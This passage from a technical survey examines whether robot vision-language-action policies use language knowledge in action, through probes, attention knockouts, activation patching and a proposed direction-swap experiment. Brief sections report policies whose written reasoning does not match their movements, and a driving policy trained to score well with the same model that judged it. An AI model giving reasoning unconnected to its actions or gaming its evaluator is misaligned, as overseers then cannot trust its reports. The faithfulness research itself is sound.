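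The comparison is unreliable for π0. PaliGemma, its source model, scored between 47% and 53% in every category, including 47% on colour, where π0 scored 86% through action. The prompt probably didn't suit PaliGemma, which may have given nearly the same reply every time. It is unlikely that PaliGemma can't recognise colours and that robot training taught π0 to do so from scratch, since the model behind π0.5 could answer questions about images in tests by Aissi and colleagues.

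Wording also affects stronger models. The team usually asked the vision-language models whether they could see the thing in question and on which side. When the team instead used the robot's kind of instruction ("Put cube on…"), still asking for an answer in text, Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 55% on emotion and from 81% to 50% on symmetry. Most scores fell less and stayed well above those of most policies, but some of the gap between words and action may come from phrasing the prompt as a command rather than a question.

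The results for Xiaomi's policy come closer to comparing answers in words and through action within one policy. Its developers found that it kept most of its question-answering scores after robot training, but in Act2Answer it chose at chance level on attribute, state, counting and time. These results are consistent with a policy that can answer more questions in words than through action. However, the two tests used different questions and possibly different checkpoints.

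A failed action can also follow a correct choice. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, tested GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-Spatial tasks in which a landmark tells the robot which of two bowls to take. They replaced the landmark's name with synonyms, such as "sideboard" for "wooden cabinet". When asked in text, the model that the policy's backbone came from picked the right bowl in 199 of 200 cases. On the cabinet task, the robot approached the right bowl in 223 of 250 episodes and never approached the other one, but it completed the task in only 169 (67.6%). With the original wording, it completed the task in all 50 episodes. With made-up words, it approached the right bowl in just 4 of 150 episodes, so the synonym's meaning influenced the choice.

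If a robot is scored only on success rate, a failure in execution can look like a failure to understand a synonym in the instruction. Scoring choice and execution separately avoids this mistake. *Labference* (2026) does this for laboratory robots, and reports that a GPT-driven controller picked the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight of them.

### Looking for the answer inside the policy

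Kachaev and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of each layer to find out whether the policies still contained the answers. The probes predicted which of the two pictures was correct, regardless of which one the arm chose, so they could succeed in episodes where the robot failed. The team plotted the results for emotion, attribute, state and counting.

Accuracy generally peaked in the middle layers of the backbone and fell, often to near chance, towards the layers that produce the action. The next table gives the accuracy at the best layer, averaged over tasks. SmolVLA is a small open VLA.

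| Policy | Backbone | Action part | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | 75.2% | 72.6% | 0.87 |
| Xiaomi | 68.0% | 65.0% | 0.82 |
| SpatialVLA | 65.7% | 62.6% | 0.78 |
| OpenVLA | 68.7% | 64.6% | 0.77 |
| SmolVLA | 63.2% | 57.7% | 0.58 |
| π0 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 0.36 |

Retention is meant to express how much of the backbone's signal reaches the action part. The paper prints the formula as

Retention = max(s_exp − c) / (max(s_exp − c) + ε)

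where s_exp is the accuracy at a layer of the action part, c is chance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The same quantity appears above and below the line, so every policy with a clear signal would score almost exactly 1. The formula is probably a misprint, because the published values fit one with the backbone's accuracy, s_bb, in the denominator:

Retention = max(s_exp − c) / (max(s_bb − c) + ε)

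For π0 this gives 5.4 / 15.0 = 0.36, as published. For Magma it gives 22.6 / 25.2 = 0.90 instead of the published 0.87. The team may have calculated retention for each task and then averaged the results, which would explain the difference.

On this reading, π0 loses nearly two thirds of the signal and Magma about an eighth. A probe on OpenVLA's backbone could identify the correct picture about 69% of the time, but the arm chose at chance in all four plotted categories. That fits the idea that language features are present but unused in control. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in π0.5. Its hidden states revealed the newly instructed object, but the robot went for the scene's usual one in 86.5% of trials.

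However, the signals are weak. Picking the best of many layers inflates the accuracy, and the team report no control with shuffled labels. Retention is also hard to compare across designs, because OpenVLA has no action expert and its "action part" can't be the same kind of component as π0's. The fading in π0's upper backbone layers doesn't explain why the answer is missing from its action expert, because the expert also attends to the middle layers.

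### Whether co-training closes the gap

Three of the policies in Act2Answer trained on image-text and robot data together: Magma, Xiaomi's policy and InternVLA-M1. They average 72%, 62% and 56% over the twelve categories. SpatialVLA, OpenVLA and π0, which trained mainly on robot data, average 56%, 53% and 50%. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that co-training is associated with better use of knowledge in action. The association depends on Magma and Xiaomi's policy, since InternVLA-M1 does no better than SpatialVLA.

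Magma's result on celebrities supports some sharing between language knowledge and action. Robot demonstrations are unlikely to teach a policy what a particular actor looks like, so Magma probably learned this from other data, and the knowledge influenced where the arm put the cube. As with the unfamiliar objects in the experiments by Driess and colleagues, the result concerns only the choice of target, not how the arm gets there.

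It is less clear that co-training caused the difference, because the six policies also differ in their backbones, robot data and action outputs. In a controlled comparison, co-training lowered a policy's success at answering questions through action. In *RoboSemanticBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated two-armed robot multiple-choice questions, such as what 27 minus 17 is. Each option corresponded to a block, and the robot had to place the correct block in an answer zone. They trained one policy, QwenGR00T, on demonstrations of this task with and without added question answering about robot videos. With the added questions, its average success fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, and it fell in all six sets of tasks.

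Each version was trained only once, and questions about robot videos differ from the broad web data that Magma had. Both versions also performed poorly. The sets offered either four or ten options, so a robot that always grasped a block at random would succeed 17.5% of the time on average. QwenGR00T grasped a block in 95% of episodes, so it could perform the movement but often chose the wrong block. π0.5, which is also co-trained, had the highest success rate of the nine policies tested, at 21.8%. The team think its training on subtask descriptions may have helped. VLM4VLA likewise found that training on relevant questions before robot training didn't improve control.

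### Written reasons and the movements that follow

Some policies write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can compare words and movement in the same checkpoint and episode. *RoboSemanticBench* introduces one such policy, ReasoningVLA, which solves the question in text, names the correct block and then moves. Its average success was 16.0%, better than QwenGR00T's but still poor. In about 90% of the arithmetic episodes where it grasped a block but failed the task, it had named the right block in its text and then grasped a different one.

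This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that a policy can give the answer in words and not act on it. ReasoningVLA's design may be partly responsible, because its action expert receives information from the backbone only through eight extra positions after the text, and the name of the block has to pass through them to reach the arm.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in driving. It calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Earlier work such as *Do What You Say* (2025) compared a written plan with the outcome of the actions. Foutter and colleagues consider this comparison too weak, because a plan can match the action even when the reasons given for it are false or unconnected.

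Their policy writes a description of the scene, a justification and a pair of decisions about speed and steering, and then outputs 24 points for the car to follow. They check five links:

1. from the camera image to the description
2. from the description to the justification
3. from the justification to the decisions
4. from the decisions to the path
5. from the justification directly to the path

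A response counts as consistent only if all five links hold. If the text says the car should brake for a cyclist but the path has the car speed up, the fifth link fails.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged these links for a large set of examples, and agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95% of the cases compared. The team then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce Gemini's judgments. During reinforcement learning, the policy received rewards for staying close to a human driver's path and for responses that Pinocchio rated as consistent.

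On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the resulting policy's responses were consistent, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded for its path alone and 57.5% for one also rewarded when its reasoning matched an expert's. The policy's average path error was only about 4% larger than with the path reward alone. However, Gemini judged the responses both in training and in this final test, so the policy had in effect been trained to score well with the model that evaluated it.

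The team also tested whether training for consistency made the policy more responsive to unusual events. They had Gemini paint hazards such as fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists into 66 of the German scenes, then checked whether the policy's reasoning and path both responded to the hazard for matching reasons. They did in 7.6% of cases for the new policy and 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an established driving policy, which is the reported 1.6-fold improvement. With only 66 scenes, that is about five successes against three. The version trained on the path alone also had about three, so the evidence for better responsiveness is weak.

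The new policy's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of cases, but its reasoning did so in only 18.2%, so the car often reacted to a hazard that its reasoning didn't mention. Even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the reasoning produced the movement, since a policy could write a fitting explanation while computing its path another way. Foutter and colleagues therefore describe their measure as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

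Changing the written reasoning and watching the movement is a stronger test. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with two policies in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy, was about to turn left on a yellow arrow, and its written reasoning was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the team substituted correct reasoning, the policy's planned path showed the car slowing towards a stop. DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms, wrote that it had grasped a box of cream cheese when it hadn't. Correcting that claim barely changed its next movements.

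The team then steered both policies towards correct reasoning while the policies were generating it. For Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell by 30.4% on a set of difficult drives. For DeepThinkVLA, correct claims about whether it was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate on a harder version of LIBERO hardly changed. These edits test whether a policy acts on its written reasoning, but they don't show which internal features carry an instruction to the arm.

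## Blocking and patching the route from instruction to action

An instruction enters the network at the word positions and has to affect the robot's movement. Researchers trace its route by blocking a connection inside the network (attention knockout) or by replacing a hidden state with one from another run (activation patching).

### How the two interventions work

Attention knockout stops one group of positions from attending to another. The researcher adds a mask M to the attention scores before the softmax:

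Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) · V

Here d is the length of each query. As in the attention equations for gradient insulation, the mask is 0 for an open connection and −∞ for a blocked one. Suppose a movement position gives 50% of its attention to the image patch with the dirty cup, 30% to the word "dirty" and 20% to the patch with the gripper. If the researcher blocks the word, its share drops to zero, and the softmax raises the cup patch to 71% and the gripper patch to 29%. The model's weights, the images and the instruction stay the same. The researcher runs the robot with the word blocked and counts how often it still succeeds.

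Researchers can also use activation patching with the scene fixed and only the instruction changed. They save the hidden states from a run with "pick up the dirty cup" and copy the state at a single layer and position into a run with "pick up the clean cup". They then measure how far the movement shifts towards the dirty cup.

A knockout tests whether a connection is necessary. If the robot fails with the connection blocked, it needed that connection under those conditions. If it succeeds, it can do the task without the connection but may still use it normally. Patching tests whether a state is sufficient. If patching in one state from the "dirty" run sends the arm to the dirty cup, that state carries enough information to redirect the arm while the rest of the network works as before.

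### Hiding the words from the action expert

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, May 2026) applied knockouts to π0.5 and OpenVLA, with 200 episodes per LIBERO suite in each condition. It distinguished an encoding stage, in which the backbone processes the images and the instruction, from an action stage, in which the policy generates movements from the result. The table gives π0.5's success rates when the mask covered every layer.

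| Blocked connection in π0.5 | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| From action expert to text | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
| From action expert to images | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text, during encoding | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text, and from expert to text | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 71.5% |

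LIBERO-Goal is the most informative suite here because its ten tasks share one scene, so the scene doesn't reveal which task to do. When the team hid all the text from the expert, it could learn the task only from the image positions, and it still succeeded in 96.5% of episodes. The image positions must therefore have contained the instruction, which is possible because π0.5's backbone lets image and word positions attend to each other.

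When the team blocked that exchange, success fell to 11.5%, about what a policy would get by carrying out one of the ten tasks at random. Jiang and colleagues got almost the same result, 11.7%, without altering the network, by replacing the instruction with a random sentence. So the instruction matters a great deal in this suite, but it reaches the expert after the backbone has mixed it into the image positions.

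A researcher who inspected only the word positions would miss that the expert can do the task without attending to them. The logit lens might still return "dirty" and "cup" at those positions.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the object's name in the instruction and measured how much the keys at each image position changed. In π0.5, the keys at patches showing either of the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those at patches showing neither. In π0, the keys at the named objects' patches changed only about half as much as those at the other patches. π0.5's backbone therefore seems to connect an object's name with its place in the image, while π0's does not.

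Success on LIBERO-Long, an apparent exception, fell to 39.0% when the expert couldn't attend to any text, but this drop may have little to do with the words themselves. Hiding only the words of the instruction left success at 86.0%, while hiding only the marker that opens the text and the newline that ends it reduced it to 57.5%. The opening marker normally receives 28 to 45% of the attention from other positions, so blocking it forces a lot of attention elsewhere. The two tokens may also carry information from the instruction, since they can attend to it.

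### OpenVLA depends on its text positions

OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 70.5% to 0% when its action tokens could not attend to the text. The model places the image before the instruction text, and each position can attend only to earlier ones, so information can pass from the image positions to the text positions but not back.

Hiding the image from the action tokens had a milder effect in OpenVLA than in π0.5. OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of episodes on LIBERO-Spatial and 32.5% on LIBERO-Object, but in only 16.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 1.0% on LIBERO-Long. The action tokens probably still received some image information through the text positions.

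OpenVLA's total failure without text does not show that it follows language more closely than π0.5, because the mask also removed the visual information at the text positions and the fixed wording of the prompt. None of the all-layer runs hid only the words that describe OpenVLA's task.

### A dispensable route can still steer the arm

π0.5's 96.5% on LIBERO-Goal might suggest that the direct route from words to expert hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues found that it can matter a lot once objects move. In five LIBERO-Object tasks, they swapped the requested object with another, so that it was no longer where the demonstrators had always found it. They counted a reach when the gripper first closed on the requested object. They excluded reaches in two tasks where the object had moved to a place that the policy knew from other tasks, since the arm might have gone there anyway.

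They then blocked each route separately. One mask stopped the image positions from attending to the instruction, and the other stopped the expert from doing so. They ran 200 episodes in each condition.

| Blocked route in π0.5 | Reaches to the moved object | First closes at its old place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Through image positions | 0 | 112 |
| Direct from words to expert | 64 | 61 |
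| Both | 4 | 86 |

Blocking the image route eliminated the reaches, and blocking the direct route more than doubled them. The instruction therefore seems to guide the arm to the object's current position through the image route and to its usual position through the direct route. When the object is in its usual position, both routes lead to the same spot, and blocking the direct route left 199 reaches out of 200. Testing only familiar scenes would not have revealed the direct route's influence.

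The team checked that each mask fully blocked its route. With the image route blocked, reordering the instruction's words didn't change any keys or values at the image positions. With the direct route blocked, replacing the instruction's keys and values didn't change the movement.

They also fed a different instruction through the direct route while the image positions kept the original one. In a task with orange juice, the arm then went to the second object's usual place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the expert attended to the original instruction or to none.

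This result is mixed evidence for inferring how a policy controls the arm from how it answers questions. π0.5 has information linking a name to the right object in the current picture, and that information influences the arm, but another effect of the same instruction usually overrides it. A policy like this could correctly answer a question about where the soup is and then reach for where it used to be.

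The link between name and object seems to come from pretraining. When the team moved an object, attention from its name followed it in PaliGemma and in π0.5, but not in π0 or π0-FAST. This difference existed before fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0.5's co-training on web data may explain it, but the three policies differ in other ways too.

Zhang and colleagues used the same masks to correct the policy. At each denoising step, they computed the expert's predicted direction v with and without each route. This gave them the contribution of the image route, v_g, and of the direct route, v_d. They then moved the guess along

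ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

which amplifies the image route and cancels the direct one. (For v_g they blocked only the main camera's access to the names of objects.) Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%, without any retraining. The same correction took π0's reaches only from 0 to 1.2%. This is further evidence that π0 lacks a usable link between the name and the moved object, though it returns to the old place just as π0.5 usually does.

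### Patching the action expert

Knockouts don't show whether a particular state is enough to change the movement, and Shi and colleagues leave patching to future work. Wulff and Cangelosi used it in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, a study from October 2026. They sampled 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and altered each instruction in up to five ways:

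- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym, such as "cup" for "mug"
- replacing it with a broader term, such as "kitchen appliance" for "microwave"
- reversing a direction, such as "left plate" to "right plate"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene, such as a trombone
- deleting the whole instruction

They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with the original and the altered instruction. They then copied the attention output at one layer of the action-producing part from the original run into the altered one. The effect of a layer is the resulting change in the flow-matching error, measured against the demonstrated movement:

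effect = error(altered run with patch) − error(altered run)

Patching every layer and position takes a long time, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the two runs' activations by the gradient of the error. They then patched selected layers directly to check the estimates. For GR00T, the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the gradient estimates don't reliably show where language acts in that model.

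In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten of 32 layers. They rose and fell at regular intervals that matched the spacing of the layers where the decoder takes in information from the backbone. Reversed directions had the largest effects, especially in layers 3, 5 and 7.

In π0.5, the gradient estimates indicated strong effects in the earliest layers, layer 6 and the layers after 12, with a peak in layer 1 for reversed directions. Direct patching also found strong effects in early layers, but for reversed directions it contradicted the estimates in layers 2, 3, 5 and 14. Those estimates were close to zero (0.0002 to 0.0013), while direct patching found much larger effects of the opposite sign. The paper also interprets the sign of an effect in two incompatible ways, so the sizes of the effects are more trustworthy than their signs.

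Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect in either model. In GR00T, it had about the same effect as using a synonym. This may be due more to LIBERO-Long than to the models, since a wrong noun should matter little if the scene already makes the object clear. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the nouns in π0.5's instructions with random ones, its success rate rose from 92.4% to 94.2% on LIBERO-Long but fell from 98.0% to 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal.

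Jiang and colleagues also applied each policy's action output map to its intermediate states. This is equivalent to the logit lens, but it produces movements instead of words. Random sentences changed these intermediate movements the most, naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an absent object changed them the least.

Wulff and Cangelosi measured every error against the demonstration for the original instruction, and no robot moved in their experiments. Their results show that the instruction influences the predicted movement, but not that the policy interprets it correctly. If changing "left" to "right" raises the error, the predicted movement may be toward the right-hand plate or toward somewhere useless.

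### Which object, and where it is

To check where a patched arm goes, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, compared its path with a reference. They ran over 775,000 patches on π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, another open VLA. For each scene, they recorded the path τₒ for the original instruction and the path τᵣ for an instruction naming the other object. They scored the patched path τₚ by how far it had moved from the first towards the second:

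E = ⟨τₚ − τₒ, τᵣ − τₒ⟩ / ‖τᵣ − τₒ‖²

For example, if the original path ends 10 cm to the left, the reference path ends 10 cm to the right, and the patched path ends 4 cm to the right, then E = (14 × 20) / 20² = 0.7 for the endpoint.

They first patched only what the expert receives from the backbone, leaving the backbone's computation unchanged. In π0.5, replacing this input at the best single layer gave an E of over 0.35, and replacing it at three neighbouring layers gave over 0.7. In MolmoBot, the effect was similarly concentrated around layer 24 of 36. In MolmoAct2, the effect was weaker, at just over 0.4 for three layers.

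The team also tested these layers in complete tasks. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when its expert could attend only to backbone layers 14 to 16, and in 64 of 100 with all 18 layers. In simulation, a MolmoBot trained with connections at only layers 23 to 25 did about as well as the original (46.7% against 46.9%). When the team adapted the original to use a single layer, it scored 17.8% with layer 12 and 44.5% with layer 24. The expert can therefore get most of what it needs from a narrow, well-chosen band of layers.

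Patching states inside the backbone showed that, in the early and middle layers, the state at the noun ("banana") determined which object the arm reached for. In later layers, states at other text positions carried the object's location, and in π0.5 the image positions carried it too. This fits the knockout results. The noun can matter early on even if the expert never attends to it, because the backbone has moved its information to other positions by the time the expert uses it.

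These results are consistent with a policy that uses language features to choose a target and different features to reach it. But each patch replaced a whole hidden state, so patching can't isolate which direction in the state at "banana" steers the arm. It might be the direction that the unembedding maps to the word "banana", or another one.

### Why similar representations may have different uses

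Shi and colleagues also measured how much robot training had changed each model's representations. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of hidden states recorded on the same examples:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one example's hidden state before training, and the matching row of Y is that example's hidden state after training. The researcher first subtracts each set's average state from its rows. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if examples that were similar before training are still similar in the same way, and it falls towards 0 as that pattern disappears.

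By this measure, π0.5's text representations changed more, while OpenVLA's changes were mainly in its visual and combined image-text representations. Shi and colleagues interpret the change in π0.5 as text representations turning into features for control. That is plausible, but CKA can't establish it because it doesn't measure how later parts of the network use a representation.

The toy policy with four numbers and separate readouts shows why. Suppose training swaps the first and third numbers in every hidden state but leaves the readouts alone. Distances between examples stay the same, so CKA is exactly 1. But the state (3, 1, −2, 4) becomes (−2, 1, 3, 4), so the policy answers "right" instead of "left" and moves the arm 3 cm right instead of 2 cm left.

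A large change in a model's representations may not affect its actions, because the change may lie in directions that later parts of the model don't use. A small change can also have a large effect. In GR00T, Wulff and Cangelosi found that reversing a direction in the instruction barely changed CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of representations are, but had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement. They suggest this is because words like "left" and "right" have similar representations, even though they call for very different actions.

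There are also practical reasons for caution. Shi and colleagues averaged hidden states over positions and used captions and instructions phrased as descriptions of photos, not the prompts the robot receives. They had no baseline with random features or shuffled examples.

### Unfamiliar states and task-tuned checkpoints

On LIBERO-Long, blocking the exchange between images and text cut π0.5's success to 0%, but hiding the text from the expert as well raised it to 71.5%. The second mask can't have given the expert any new information. Probably, the text positions held states unlike any in the expert's training because they had never attended to an image, and hiding them removed the disturbance. The 0% from the first knockout therefore doesn't show that the policy lacked information it needed.

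This objection applies less to the drop on LIBERO-Goal. Adding the second mask there left success at 10.5%, and the random sentences, which involve no mask, had about the same effect. Patching has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the network may never have processed the copied state together with the states around it.

Findings about one model may also depend on the checkpoint and the choice of scenes. Zhang and colleagues asked π0.5 for a different object without moving anything in the scene. In 157 of 200 episodes, it went to the place where that object had stood in training, and in 36 it went to the scene's usual target. But in a similar test by Jiang and colleagues, π0.5 mostly went for the usual target.

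These experiments are also weak evidence about policies that still answer questions well. Shi and colleagues used a π0.5 checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO, and Wulff and Cangelosi used checkpoints fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. Neither team reports VQA scores, but their checkpoints may have answered poorly, since the π0.5 policy that Aissi and colleagues tested on LIBERO answered few questions correctly before they merged it. In a policy such as Xiaomi's, which kept most of its VQA scores, the instruction might take a different route to the arm.

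## An experiment that would tell the cases apart

To learn whether a policy that answers questions well also uses the features behind its answers to control its arm, researchers would have to measure its question answering and change its internal features in the same checkpoint. No published study appears to have done both for a robot policy. The experiment described here is only a proposal, but its main steps use methods already tried on robot policies, language models or vision-language models.

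The researchers would find the few directions in the backbone that determine the policy's answer to "Which cup is dirty?" Then they would tell the robot to pick up the dirty cup, change only those directions while it moves, and watch which cup it reaches for.

### Choosing a policy and a task

The experiment needs a single checkpoint that answers questions well, follows the instruction and completes the task. Xiaomi's policy is a good candidate because it kept most of its VQA scores, which were measured on the same frozen backbone that its action expert uses. The policy in *MolmoAct* (2025) is also co-trained and is fully open, but it outputs action tokens. Its successor has an action expert, and patching experiments have already located the layers that matter most to it. However, *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports its 63.8% average on 13 benchmarks for the vision-language model the policy starts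 from, so anyone running the experiment would have to score the finished policy.

Experimenters would take three measurements before any intervention: a standard VQA score, the accuracy of answers about the robot's own camera images, and task success. The camera-image measurement is necessary because a policy may answer questions about web photographs well but questions about its own workspace badly.

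Dirty cups might be too hard for the policy to recognise. In the tests by Kachaev and colleagues, Xiaomi's policy did well on colour and shape when it answered through action, but only guessed at the states of objects. The experiment needs a property that the policy handles well both in words and through action. From here on, "dirty" stands for that property. Colour would probably work, but knowledge that must have come from the web, such as the identities of the celebrities that Magma recognised, would make a stronger test.

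Every scene also has to allow two tasks, picking up the dirty cup and picking up the clean one, so that only the instruction determines the target. LIBERO-Goal has this property. Hou and Zhao (2026) built more scenes of this kind in *LangGap* by varying the instruction over a fixed table layout. Extra training on such instructions raised success from 0% to 90% for a single task, but only to 28% for many tasks at once. If a policy needs extra training to pass this stage, the researchers have to remeasure its VQA score afterwards.

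### Finding the directions behind an answer

The researchers would record the policy's hidden states while it answers questions about pairs of scenes that differ only in which cup is dirty. To locate the answer, they could follow the method in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which used 197 pairs of images and a vision-language model with 36 layers. At each layer in turn, that experiment replaced the state at the last position of the prompt with the state from the paired image and checked how the answer changed.

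The researchers should look for the direction at positions shared by the question and the command, such as the image patches and the word "dirty". The last position is a poor choice for a robot because the model doesn't produce an answer there when given a command, so a direction found there might only select the word "left".

Let the columns of D be a small number of perpendicular directions of length 1. A swap along them is

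h′ = h + DDᵀ(s − h)

where h is the state in the current scene and s is the state in the scene where the other cup is dirty. The swap copies the part of s that lies along D and leaves the rest of h alone. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses a swap of this type in visual question answering. In one example, the model sees a flag and has to name the capital of its country, so it must use the concept rather than just name it. The equivalent for cups would be "Which cup should go in the dishwasher?"

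The researchers would also erase the directions by setting them to their average value μ:

h′ = h − DDᵀ(h − μ)

A swap can redirect the arm through a pathway that is normally inactive, while erasing tests whether the arm ordinarily needs those directions.

If D is the average difference between the two kinds of scene, which is the obvious choice, a policy can appear to share features that it doesn't share. In the toy policy with separate readouts, suppose the state is (3, 1, −2, 4) when the left cup is dirty and (1, 3, 2, 4) when the right one is. The difference, (−2, 2, 4, 0), combines the answer and the movement in one direction, so a swap along it changes the answer to "right" and also sends the arm right. Swapping only the first two numbers gives (1, 3, −2, 4), and the policy then answers "right" but still moves 2 cm left.

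To avoid this, the researchers should vary the layout so that answers and movements aren't correlated. The same spot on the table should hold the left cup in some scenes and the right cup in others, and the gripper should sometimes start to the left of both cups. They can then train D to flip the answer with as few directions as possible, and test it on scenes they didn't use for training.

They also need a suitable s at every step while the robot moves. A recorded state can be out of date. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, experimenters moved the object 10 to 15 cm and then replayed a whole recorded state in a real robot's action expert. The arm went to the object's recorded position in all 50 trials. In simulation, the researchers can keep s current by rendering a second copy of the scene at each step, with the arm in the same pose and the dirt on the other cup.

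### What each arrangement predicts

Suppose the left cup is dirty and the robot's instruction is to pick it up. The researchers swap in the answer directions from a scene where the right cup is dirty. For comparison, they also swap the whole hidden state at the same layers and positions.

| Arrangement | Spoken answer after the swap | Arm, answer directions swapped | Arm, whole state swapped | Vocabulary projection during control | Probes during control |
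|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and readable features | Changes to "right" | Goes right | Goes right | The swapped directions give words like "dirty" or "left" | Recover the target from the answer directions |
| Separate features that other tools can read | Changes to "right" | Still goes left | Goes right | The directions that move the arm give no meaningful words | Recover the target from other directions, and swapping those moves the arm |
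| Separate features that current tools can't identify | Changes to "right" | Still goes left | Goes right | No meaningful words | Find no directions that move the arm when swapped |
| Language features present but unused | Changes to "right" | Still goes left | Still goes left | May still give words like "dirty" | May recover the dirty cup's position, but the arm doesn't depend on it |

The spoken answer changes in every row because the researchers chose the directions to change it. That column checks that the edit works. The last arrangement should also be detectable before any intervention, since such a robot goes left even when the right cup is dirty.

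Probes alone can't tell the cases apart. Jiang and colleagues could read the requested object from π0.5's internal states at the instruction's words, even though the robot usually went for another object. High probe accuracy is unsurprising at those words because the instruction names the object.

The swap could also change both the answer and the reach while the directions give no meaningful words. The features would then be shared but not readable as words, so the last step of the inference would fail even though the earlier ones held. This could easily happen at image patches, where the model never has to output a word.

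If the swap moves the arm, the directions might encode which cup the robot should take or where that cup is. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* separates these by changing both the scene and the instruction while keeping the target in the same place. For the cups, the second scene would have the clean cup on the left and an instruction to pick up the clean cup. Copying "left" would then change nothing, whereas copying "clean" would send the arm to the clean cup on the right. Copying the layout of the cups would also send the arm right, so the researchers have to compare edits at the instruction's words with edits at the image patches to distinguish these last two cases.

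In that study, replacing everything the expert received at one layer or three neighbouring layers shifted the arm's path by at most 0.022 in this comparison, where 1 is the full path to the other object. So the information seems to have concerned a location by the time it reached the expert. If the answer directions encode which cup to take, intervening on them in early layers would therefore move the arm, but intervening in late layers would not.

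### Running the test in reverse

The researchers should also start from control, by finding a few internal directions that redirect the arm when swapped and then swapping them while the policy answers a question about the same scene.

If swapping values along either the answer directions or the control directions changes both the answer and the arm's movement, the features are probably shared. If swaps along the answer directions change the movement but swaps along the control directions don't change the answer, the policy may use language features to pick a target and then compute the movement in features that answers don't depend on. The researchers should check that the control directions are active during the question, because otherwise the swapped values may be nearly identical and the swap will have little effect.

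*Not All Features Are Created Equal* contains half of this reverse test. The experimenters replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words and added a single direction at the instruction's positions in layer 2 of the backbone. The robot completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 when it received the real instruction. It completed the task in 6 episodes with a random direction of the same size and in 2 with the direction for a different task.

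That direction can steer the robot, but nobody has reported how it affects the policy's answers. An easy first experiment would be to add it while the policy answers "Which object should the robot pick up?", though a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO may answer too poorly for the result to be informative.

### Controls

The most obvious control is to swap random directions, and these swaps should change the state by the same distance as the real ones. Matching only the number of directions isn't enough, because in a state of 2,048 numbers, 20 random directions contain about 1% of the variance on average, while the answer directions may contain far more. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) adds a stricter control for language models, erasing answer directions taken from a separately trained model. For the robot, the researchers could use directions that encode the answer to another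 question about the scene, such as whether a drawer is open.

Experimenters also need a swap of similar size that they know changes the action. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replacing all 1,024 numbers in one layer of π0.5's expert with those from another task made the policy fail completely on four of five pairs of tasks. Replacing only the 20 numbers that best distinguished the goals left success at 100% on three pairs and 67% on a fourth. The paper interprets this as evidence that goals and movements are separable. But replacing 15 numbers that encode the movement showed the same pattern, so both edits may have been too small to have an effect.

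Unrelated questions can show whether an edit has damaged the model. After the swap, the policy should still name the colour of the table, and its VQA score should stay about the same. Researchers can also check how far the edited states are from normal ones, although an effect isn't always due to the states being unusual. When experimenters copied states from another task into π0.5's expert, the resulting states were far outside the normal range, and the robot followed the other task's path in 99.6% of episodes. Random states at least as unusual did no better than chance at making it do so.

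Testing one layer and one set of positions won't be enough. The direction that steered π0.5 worked in layers 2 and 5, after a pilot had found nothing in layers 9 and 13. In SmolVLA, adding the same direction at every instruction position failed in all 150 episodes, but using a different edit for each position succeeded in 26 of 50. A team that tried only the first method could have wrongly concluded that SmolVLA's backbone doesn't carry the goal.

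Searching many layers creates a different risk, because the best of many results will look good partly by luck. The researchers should search on one set of scenes, write down the chosen layers and the analysis, and then run the main test on new scenes. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which swapped object names in a policy's instruction and in its written reasoning, similarly fixed its plan before the confirmatory run. The search should use real swaps rather than gradient estimates, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found unreliable for π0.5.

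### How many episodes the test needs

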